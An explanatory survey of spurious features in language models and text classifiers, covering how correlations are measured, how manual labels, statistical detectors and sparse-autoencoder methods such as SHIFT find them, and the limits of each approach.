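# Finding Spurious Features in Language Models: Manual Labels, Automated Discovery and Instructions to Ignore Them

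## What makes a feature spurious

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with an answer in some data, or that shifts a model's answer, but has no bearing on the right answer. A feature is anything about an input that one can name and check, such as a word, the length of a text, or the gender of a job applicant. Language models pick up many spurious features from their large training datasets, along with the features that matter. Researchers also use the terms "shortcuts", "artifacts" and "dataset bias" to mean much the same thing.

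Film reviews are a standard example. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier to sort sentences from reviews into positive and negative. The classifier gives every word a weight and classifies a sentence by the sum of its words' weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews and his name tends to turn up in positive sentences. The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal got a larger negative weight than the word "failure". These weights don't reduce accuracy much while new reviews resemble old ones. But if Spielberg makes a bad film, his name will push the classifier towards calling its reviews positive, whatever the reviewers wrote.

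To call "Spielberg" spurious is to claim that the name correlates with positive labels in the data, that the classifier relies on it, and that it should not affect the task of judging whether a sentence praises a film. People often conflate these claims, although they need different evidence. Showing the correlation requires counts from a dataset, showing the reliance requires experiments on the model, and the third claim requires a decision about what the task is.

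### Correlation in the data

Predictivity and the odds ratio both measure how strongly a feature is associated with a label. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines predictivity as P(Y = y_s | S = s), where S is the feature, s is its value, Y is the correct label, and y_s is the label associated with s. This is the share of inputs with feature value s whose correct label is y_s. The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the feature is present by the odds when it is absent. An invented table of 2,000 texts shows both.

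| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with the word | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Texts without the word | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The predictivity of the word for the positive label is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The odds of a positive label are 600/400 = 1.5 with the word and 400/600 ≈ 0.67 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Predictivity alone can mislead because it leaves out the texts without the word. If 600 of those texts were positive too, the predictivity would still be 0.6, but the word would carry no information about the label and the odds ratio would be 1.

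A real case comes from MNLI, a dataset that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built to test natural language inference. Each of its 433,000 items pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must classify the pair as entailment, contradiction or neither ("neutral"). The premises come from ten genres of American English. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that the word "never" in MNLI has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. Since the three labels are about equally common, this gives a predictivity of roughly 0.59, against a baseline of one third. Part of the reason, according to Joshi, Pan and He (2022) in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural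 Language Alike?*, is that crowdworkers tended to negate the premise when they needed a false sentence.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model habits like this one as a filter. Suppose that a word is equally common in positive and negative texts, but that a writer who thinks of a negative text containing it discards the text with probability r and starts again. Among the remaining texts with the word, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r). With r = 1/3 this gives 0.6, the figure in the invented table. Collecting more texts from the same writers leaves the share at 0.6 and only makes the difference from 0.5 easier to detect. The test statistic is z = (0.6 − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), where n is the number of texts with the word. At 50 texts z is 1.4, which could well be chance. At 1,000 it is 6.3, which is significant even after a strict multiple-testing correction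 (a higher threshold for z when many features are tested at once). So significant correlations are easy to find in a large dataset, and significance alone does not show that a correlation is a problem.

### Reliance by the model

Counts in a dataset do not show which features a model trained on it will use. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same MNLI data, and found that BERT exploited cues for contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa. On sentiment data, their procedure found no exploited features. A stronger correlation also does not always mean that a model relies on a feature more. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can pick it out of the input. It reports that availability can outweigh predictivity, so a model may prefer an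 easy but less reliable cue to the core feature, the property that determines the right answer.

Weak correlations can also affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained inference model inputs that were blank except for a single word. Words strongly correlated with a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with weakly correlated words. One-word inputs are unusual, though. It is cleaner to edit a real input, producing a counterfactual pair of versions that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. The flip rate is the share of such pairs on which the model's decision changes.

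Another approach is to write examples on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI assume entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples with complete overlap support this rule and 261 contradict it, a predictivity of 0.89. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 template-made pairs, half of which break the rule or a narrower version of it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Four models, including BERT, did well on MNLI but mostly scored below 10% on the rule-breaking pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so they were answering "entailment" nearly every time.

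### The right to matter

No count or experiment can establish that a feature *ought* not to matter. Statisticians formally define a correlation as spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used this definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it will hold on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. One of Bell and Wang's examples is a correlation that is spurious by all four criteria. A system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to look at a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and so did the prevalence of the disease.

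A correlation can be spurious even if it holds up on new data. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote templates for 58,492 questions about social bias in nine categories, such as age, religion and disability. Each question describes a short scene with two people. In the ambiguous version, the text does not settle which person the question is about, and the right answer is some form of "unknown". A second version adds the missing fact. Some of the stereotypes match real averages. Older adults, for example, are more likely to have trouble hearing. A model that picks the older person in an ambiguous scene is therefore using a correlation that may hold up on new data. Parrish and colleagues still count the answer as wrong because an average does not justify a conclusion about a particular person, a judgment they could not have drawn from the data.

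Moderating online comments raises a similar problem. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released nearly two million comments with human judgements of toxicity, now known as CivilComments. Of these, 450,000 are also labelled with the identities they mention. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" correlate with toxicity because people often attack these groups, so a filter that relies on the words will also flag harmless comments. On the version of this data in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, an ordinary model had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst, was 56.0%.

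Researchers can agree on how often a word occurs with a label and still disagree about whether the word is a spurious feature. Wang and Culotta class "wonderful" as a genuine sign of praise because, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which can appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, though they grant that the word is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews. This seems right, and it means that whether a feature is spurious depends on the purpose of the system. This remains true when the search is automated. In Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure, a language model proposes the candidate features, but it is prompted to look for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task.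 A person chose that criterion, and a different one would have produced a different list of features.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Even when everyone agrees that a feature is spurious, it may be a mistake to want the model to ignore it. Joshi and colleagues compare "Spielberg" with the word "not". If the director's name is blanked out in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the sentence is still positive. But the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" are labeled a contradiction, and if "not" is blanked out, nobody can say what the label should be.

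Joshi and colleagues make the difference precise with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. "Spielberg" scores low on both, which makes it irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but far from sufficient, since many sentences containing "not" contradict nothing. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both words count as spurious. They admit that this definition is so strict that nearly every word in the language counts as spurious, because context can override the effect of almost any word.

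The distinction matters when repairing a model. In one experiment, they erased features from the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa. One was a pair of exclamation marks, which they had planted in MNLI so that it went with the neutral label. Erasing it had little effect on the model's accuracy. The other was the overlap between premise and hypothesis, which is necessary in the same way as negation. When they erased that, accuracy fell sharply, because the model needed the overlap to work out anything about how the two sentences relate.

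The difference between a director's name and "not" also matters for testing. A tester can swap the director's name and check that the answer stays the same. Changing "not" often *should* change the answer, so a high flip rate doesn't indicate a problem. The tester has to keep the word and vary the text around it, which introduces other difficulties. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs right on HANS, but 93.6% on high-overlap non-entailment pairs from MNLI itself, so how badly word overlap seems to mislead the model depends on the test set.

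It is therefore sensible to tell a model to ignore the director's name, but a bad idea to tell it to ignore the word "not". The model should instead avoid deciding on "not" *alone*, which is harder to put into an instruction and harder to check. Lamb and colleagues, who train models to follow instructions about which features to use, assume a single core feature that fully predicts the label, an assumption that fits "Spielberg" much better than "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models still have accuracies of around 50% on negated prompts, and traces this to shortcuts that favour the answer fitting the un-negated prompt. One of the models it examines, OLMo2, was sensitive to negation from early in its training but still often fails to combine the word properly with the rest of the sentence.

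### Larger models

BERT and RoBERTa are very small by current standards, but two studies suggest that much larger models still have the problem, although newer systems have since overtaken the models they tested.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, studied post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a spurious pattern. Accuracy fell most on questions about a passage, when the pattern was an approved reply that was always "no answer". With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate approved replies, average accuracy fell from 0.465 to 0.108, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored lowest, at 0.070. This is an extreme case, close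 to teaching a model to refuse. A subtler pattern, in which correct answers never came from the opening part of the passage, lowered accuracy from 0.439 to 0.320. Adding an irrelevant date to the correct answers did not lower accuracy.

Spurious features can also reach a model through the documents it consults. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up documents and give them to a model along with the question. They changed a document's style, format, sentence order or stated source, checked that its meaning and the answer survived, and counted the model's reply as stable if it stayed right or stayed wrong. When they gave a Twitter link as the source, GPT-4o was stable in 89% of cases. This figure exaggerates the everyday risk, because they had chosen cases on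 which two smaller models had been unstable. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was less stable than its base model DeepSeek-V3 on every kind of change, for instance 83.3% against 95.6% when the order of sentences changed. Some changes improved results. On questions that the small model Mistral-7B could already answer unaided, rewriting the documents in a formal academic style corrected 6.5% of its replies and spoiled 6.1%. About one reply in eight therefore changed between right and wrong, although overall accuracy barely moved.

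## Labelling words by hand and detecting them automatically

Researchers developed most methods for finding spurious features while studying small text classifiers such as BERT. They began with manual labels, human judgements that a word, a feature or a group of examples is spurious or needs checking. Because labelling is slow and people mostly look for what they already suspect, researchers later also built detectors, automated procedures that propose or test spurious features. The two approaches have always overlapped, since people used word counts to find some of the features they labelled and judged whether the detectors had found anything.

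### What people label

The most laborious kind of manual label is a test set built around an expert's hypothesis. HANS, for instance, tests the word-overlap rule and two narrower ones: that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that fit the rule and five that break it, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that a model could not fail just because a verb was unfamiliar.

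This careful design gives detailed results. BERT was right on 39% of the pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object. However, HANS only covers the rules its makers had in mind. A model could do well on it and still treat the word "never" as proof of a contradiction.

It is much quicker to show people single words and ask whether each one is a genuine or a spurious sign of the label, but each word then gets the same verdict in every context. "Joke" is a positive sign in a review that praises a comedian's jokes but a negative one in a review that calls the whole film a joke.

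People can also tag whole examples by group, where a group is a combination of a label and a feature value. For MNLI, a common scheme checks whether an example contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the sizes of the resulting six groups in a training set of 206,175 examples:

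| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 |
| Without one | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 |

The predictivity of the negation words for contradiction is therefore 11,158/14,671, or 0.76. A model that predicted "contradiction" whenever one of them appeared would be wrong on 3,513 examples, only 1.7% of the data. These errors would barely lower average accuracy, but accuracy on the two small groups would be zero.

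*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses such tags in training. Its method, group DRO, minimises the model's loss on whichever group it does worst on. The tags need not be perfect. In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the spurious feature was gender. With correct gender tags, worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, against 37.8% for ordinary training. With "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and four irrelevant attributes added, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%.

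Some features take more work to tag than others. A program can search for four words automatically, but people had to read the CivilComments data to label the identities mentioned in it. Word lists can also have gaps. The MNLI list leaves out "not", so a model could rely on that word without the tags showing it.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found the four words by counting, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They first trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% right on SNLI, an older inference dataset based on photo captions, and about 53% on MNLI, where always giving the most common label would score about 35%. Without the premises, it should have done no better than guessing. They then looked for the words most closely associated with each label, and could trace some of them to the crowdworkers' instructions.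 SNLI's guidelines used two dogs running through a field as a sample premise and animals being outdoors as its entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely associated with entailment. Models that also saw the premises seemed to use such cues too. One of them, ESIM, got 86.2% on the MNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 59.3% on the rest.

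### Stretching a few hundred labels

Counting finds words that go with a label, but it cannot tell that "Spielberg" is spurious and "masterpiece" is genuine. Wang and Culotta tried to teach a program this distinction from a small number of manual labels. They sorted sentences from film reviews and Kindle Store reviews into positive and negative, and Wikipedia discussion comments and tweets into toxic and non-toxic. For each of these four datasets, they trained a simple classifier and kept the roughly 300 words with the largest weights. Two annotators then marked a word as genuine if it ought to help determine the label, and as spurious if not. The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

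The program also needed some evidence about each word. The ideal experiment would replace the word in many sentences and ask people whether the label changed. Since that is expensive, Wang and Culotta searched their data for pairs of sentences that already came close to it. For each sentence s containing a word w, they took the five words on either side and used BERT to turn this context into a list of numbers. They then found the sentence s* that lacked w but had the most similar context around some other word. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of w is the average difference across its N sentences:

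τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y(s) − y(s*))

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" (positive) matched "it's rare to see a movie that" (negative), which adds a difference of 2 to the average for "refreshing". A positive sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive sentence that had "kevin" in the same place, which adds 0 to the average for "Spielberg". A word whose average difference is near zero is probably spurious.

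The weakness of τ is that a good match may not exist, for example for a rare word in a dataset of 10,000 sentences. τ then compares sentences that differ in many ways. Wang and Culotta therefore gave a second classifier, the word classifier, several measurements for each word: τ, τ for only the five closest matches, the similarity of the matches, the word's weight in the original classifier, and some others. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches got a larger weight (1.3) than τ (0.8). This suggests that the word classifier was partly learning what sort of context genuine words appear in, and not only what effect they have.

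They measured the word classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the last column, the labels came from the other dataset with the same task, so nobody had to label any words in the dataset under test.

| Dataset | Marked spurious | Marked genuine | AUC, own labels | AUC, borrowed labels |
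|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These figures are moderate, so the word classifier can usefully rank words for a person to check but can't replace that person. Labels from another dataset worked about as well as a dataset's own. The classifier trained on Kindle reviews correctly classified "spielberg", "russian" and "cinema" as spurious in film reviews. Its mistakes often involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

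Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested on a minority group of sentences, where a spurious word suggests the wrong label (such as a negative sentence containing "Spielberg"), and a majority group, where it suggests the right one. AUC on the minority group rose by up to 0.2 for film reviews and up to 0.3 for Kindle reviews, but AUC on the majority group fell by about 0.2. Because the majority group was larger, overall performance gradually declined. Removing spurious words is therefore only worthwhile if the minority cases matter or are expected to become more common.

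### Replacing the labels with a second dataset

Two years later, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the manual labels in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. Their method starts from a trained model and has three steps.

The first step finds the words that influence the model. BERT computes attention scores, which set how much each word contributes to the representation the classifier uses to make its prediction. Wang and colleagues weighted each score by the model's confidence in its prediction and averaged the results for each word over the whole dataset. They then took the logarithm of this average and subtracted λ/log(1 + c), where c is how often the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, rare words could rank highest by chance. At this point the list contains both genuine and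 spurious words.

In the second step, they ran the same model on another dataset for the same task, rescaled both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. "Great" matters in both film and restaurant reviews, so its difference is small. "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews, so it ranks at the top. But genuine sentiment words specific to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, also rank there.

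The third step is meant to remove these. Wang and colleagues replaced each remaining word with words of similar meaning, taken from word vectors and two public knowledge bases, and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. They reasoned that a model that understands "delicious" should also handle a synonym, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut may not. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. They discarded words whose replacement made little difference. This test is indirect, since a model might also fail because the synonym is rare or fits the sentence badly.

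To measure precision, the researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the top words, along with sample sentences, and asked whether each word determined the sentiment. Three workers judged each word. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the workers considered spurious after each step.

| | Film reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
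| Plus comparison of datasets | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Plus synonyms | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On film reviews, two thirds of the final list were false alarms, and nearly all of the improvement came from the synonyms. On kitchen reviews, the model's most influential words were mostly utensils and brands such as Pyrex and Cuisinart, so even the first step was right 78% of the time, which makes the perfect final score less impressive.

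Precision does not show how many spurious words the method missed. Estimating that requires a manual list to compare against, which Wang and colleagues had for only one dataset, a set of biographies in which a model had to tell surgeons from other physicians. Earlier researchers had reduced the number of female surgeons and male physicians so that gender predicted the job, and had listed 12 gendered words that a model should not use. The method's top 10 words included 6 of these, and its top 50 included 9.

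Wang and colleagues masked the spurious words during training and tested the models on a different kind of review, but the gains in robustness were small. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a model trained on kitchen reviews and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on electronics reviews. Accuracy on electronics reviews fell slightly, from 84.3% to 84.1%, for a model trained on film reviews. The researchers masked only words that the human judges had confirmed as spurious, so these results are for detection plus manual checking.

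In the biographies, masking during training reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell, from 94.0% to 93.3%.

### Shortcuts that appear in every dataset

The comparison between datasets works only if at least one of them lacks the shortcut. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, this is rarely true when the shortcut comes from how people created the data. Evidence from natural language inference supports their claim well. SNLI and MNLI cover different subjects, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both under similar instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues found that negation words strongly indicate contradiction in both. Comparing the two would therefore tend to classify "no" as a genuine feature.

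Changing the language may not remove the association between negation and contradiction. *IndoNLI* (2021) describes an Indonesian dataset with one part written by lay people and another by experts. In the lay part, the three words most closely associated with contradiction were all negations. In the expert part, only one of the top three was, which again suggests that the cause is how people write the sentences, not what they write about.

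Some datasets lack the usual cues. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) turned questions with right and wrong answers into statements, so nobody had to invent false sentences. Negation words were no longer among the leading signs of non-entailment, and sentence length had little or no correlation with the label. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) collected true and false claims through a game and found no word pairs in them that gave away the label, though it found many in FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset. In a study cited by *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a model that saw only the hypotheses did no better than always guessing the most common label on four of ten inference datasets.

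So the assumption is reasonable for names and products, which change with the subject, but poor for writing habits, unless the second dataset was created differently. Judging this requires knowing enough about both datasets. The method has another problem, because Wang and colleagues used one model for both datasets and did not use the second dataset's labels. If "never" is common in the second dataset, the model may give it just as much attention there, even if the word no longer predicts anything. "Spielberg" gets little attention in the second dataset because restaurant reviews hardly mention him, but this can't happen with a common word.

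### Word counts and their limits

The simplest detectors do not need a trained model at all. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ]

Here p(w, l) is the probability that an example contains the word w and has the label l. PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent, and rises as the word becomes a better sign of the label. Gardner and colleagues point out that ranking strictly by PMI puts words that occur only once at the top, so people who use it have to add arbitrary cutoffs.

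Local mutual information, or LMI, corrects for this by giving more weight to common words. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) used it to find give-away phrases in FEVER:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

This goes too far in the other direction, and very common phrases crowd out the rest. In December 2025, Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, proposed a version that uses the logarithm of the count:

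LF-LMI(w, l) = log(count(w, l)) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Three word pairs from SNLI show the difference. The LMI values use counts instead of probabilities, which does not affect the ranking. The last figure for "in the" follows from the formula.

| Word pair | Occurrences | Share labelled contradiction | LMI | Log-frequency LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 3,269 | about 2.2 |
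| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 3,097 | 7.75 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1,962 | 8.26 |

LMI ranks "in the" first, although that pair predicts contradiction only slightly better than chance. The log-frequency version ranks "nobody is" first, and its top 15 contains five pairs with a negation, compared with one in LMI's. A person can interpret the new list more easily, but it is less clear whether it better shows what models use. The new formula gives a lower rank to frequent words with slight correlations, such as "in the", and Gardner and colleagues found that such words also affect models. The correlation for "in the" is far beyond chance, with a z of about 33 by the z-test from the previous section with a baseline of one third.

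Román Jaimes used the list to create new training examples by having a language model edit each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis, with its give-away phrase, stayed the same. After further training on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary data, a small classifier got both members of a pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result does not show how the classifier would do on shortcuts that the list missed.

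Counting single words misses some shortcuts. One is the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, which is a relation between two texts. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Another is length, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. Single-word counts also miss word order, formatting and combinations of words, and they don't rank words by how much they would worry a person. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the top ten words by PMI were all insults, with no identity group among them.

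*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) looks beyond single words by learning a grammar for each dataset and searching for grammatical patterns that are associated with a label. It found such patterns in four datasets, but the method has trouble with longer texts and assumes that one parse tree can describe a pair of sentences.

### Doing without outside data, and going beyond words

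*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a pre-trained model as the point of comparison instead of a second dataset, because that model has not yet seen the task's labels. A language model represents each word as a point in a space, with related words close together. The paper compares each word's nearest neighbours before and after training on the task.

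In a controlled test, they selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. Before training, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "fooled". The model had come to treat "movie" as a word of complaint. To put a number on this, Chew and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours from before and after, gave them to a reference classifier f, and averaged the change in its predicted probability:

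score = (1/100) Σ | f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after) |

"Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the skewed reviews and 0.09 after training on a random selection. "Film", which had not been manipulated, scored 0.03 in both cases.

For real data, which has no unbiased reference classifier, they used the suspect model itself as f. Human judges considered 53% of the top 50 words for film reviews spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams studied different models and asked their judges different questions. The method also cannot find biases that the model had before training.

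The judges confirmed "not" as a spurious word for film reviews, although a model should not ignore it. They were asked whether a word is causally related to the labels, and "not" by itself is neither praise nor criticism. A detector can therefore be scored as correct for flagging a word that should not be removed.

In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied features broader than words: concepts such as food, which a review can mention in many ways. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may lean towards "positive" on seeing "Thai steak", even if that phrase never appeared in training. The researchers had ChatGPT list the concepts in each text, themselves picked out frequent ones that should not affect the answer, and then had ChatGPT label which texts contained them. On one concept with human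 labels, ChatGPT's labels were 90.4% accurate, while five human annotators agreed with each other 92.9% of the time on average.

Their measure of reliance compares accuracy with and without the concept. Suppose mentioning music raises a model's accuracy on positive film reviews by 6 points and lowers it on negative ones by 6. The bias is the difference between the two changes, 12 points. For music in film reviews, the small model DistilBERT had a bias of 12.07 after ordinary training. Most of this was not visible in overall accuracy, because the gain on positive reviews offset much of the loss on negative ones.

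Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a concept is more than a handful of words by masking the ten words with the highest PMI for each concept and retraining the model. Most of the bias remained after masking, with its average size across eight concepts falling only from 4.90 to 4.41. It grew for two concepts, colour in shoe reviews and acting in film reviews. Adding reviews in which ChatGPT had inserted the concept without changing the sentiment reduced the average more, to 2.74.

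The same kind of bias can arise from examples in a prompt, without any training. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt with eight labelled examples. When the four shoe reviews that mentioned size were all negative and the other four were positive, the model's bias for size went from 0.95 to −2.64, a shift towards "negative". Such prompts generally had smaller effects than skewed training data. Prompts with balanced examples did not remove the bias completely.

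## Finding features inside the model

Word counts and concept lists only cover features that somebody thought to include. A language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, could reveal more, because any property of the text that affects the model's answer must also affect the activations. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates.

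The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) shows one that is positive on tokens starting with a capital letter and negative on many other tokens with nothing obvious in common, so nobody could say whether a classifier should use it.

### Rewriting activations as a few active units

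A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites activations in a more readable form. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, with one number for each of its "units", and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

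‖x̂ − x‖ + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises every active unit, so after training most units are at zero on any given token. Each unit has a fixed direction, one column of W_dec, and x̂ is a constant plus a sum of the few directions whose units are active. Researchers usually call the units "features" too, but a unit is a part of the autoencoder and may not match a property of the text that people can name.

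Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on about 2 billion tokens of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 units for every number in the list of activations it reconstructed. In the model's main stream of activations, between 54 and 108 units were active on an average token, depending on the layer. The reconstructions missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and no unit represents the missing part, so it has no description.

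A person or a language model describes a unit by reading the passages that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. People find this much easier with units than with neurons. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 units that most affected a classifier of biographies averaged 81.5, and the 30 most influential neurons averaged 36.0. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so a less specialised group might have disagreed more.

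### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these descriptions in a method called SHIFT to repair the classifier. They had trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession both had a predictivity of 1, so counts from this data could not separate them, and there was no second dataset for comparison.

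Software first narrowed the units to 67 by ranking them on an attribution score, which estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if a unit were set to zero. The researchers then looked at the passages that most activated each unit and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they switched that unit off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it for removal. They kept one that responded to words like "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

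After setting the 55 units to zero, they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They also tried retraining its final step on the original skewed data. The table's gender column gives the share of biographies where the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

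| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 units off, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 units off, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

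The original classifier mostly detected gender, but with the 55 units turned off it mostly detected profession. After retraining, it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors.

SHIFT combines automated discovery with manual labels. The software could find the units the classifier used, but the units for "née" and "RN" both helped on the training data, so only a person who knew the purpose of the task could tell which one was spurious. That person had to judge only 67 units, instead of finding and labelling a balanced set of biographies.

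Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when nobody knows in advance what the unintended cue is. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the researchers who judged the units had also chosen gender as the cue. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of pronouns and first names. A cue such as the phrasing habits of one group of crowdworkers would probably be harder to spot.

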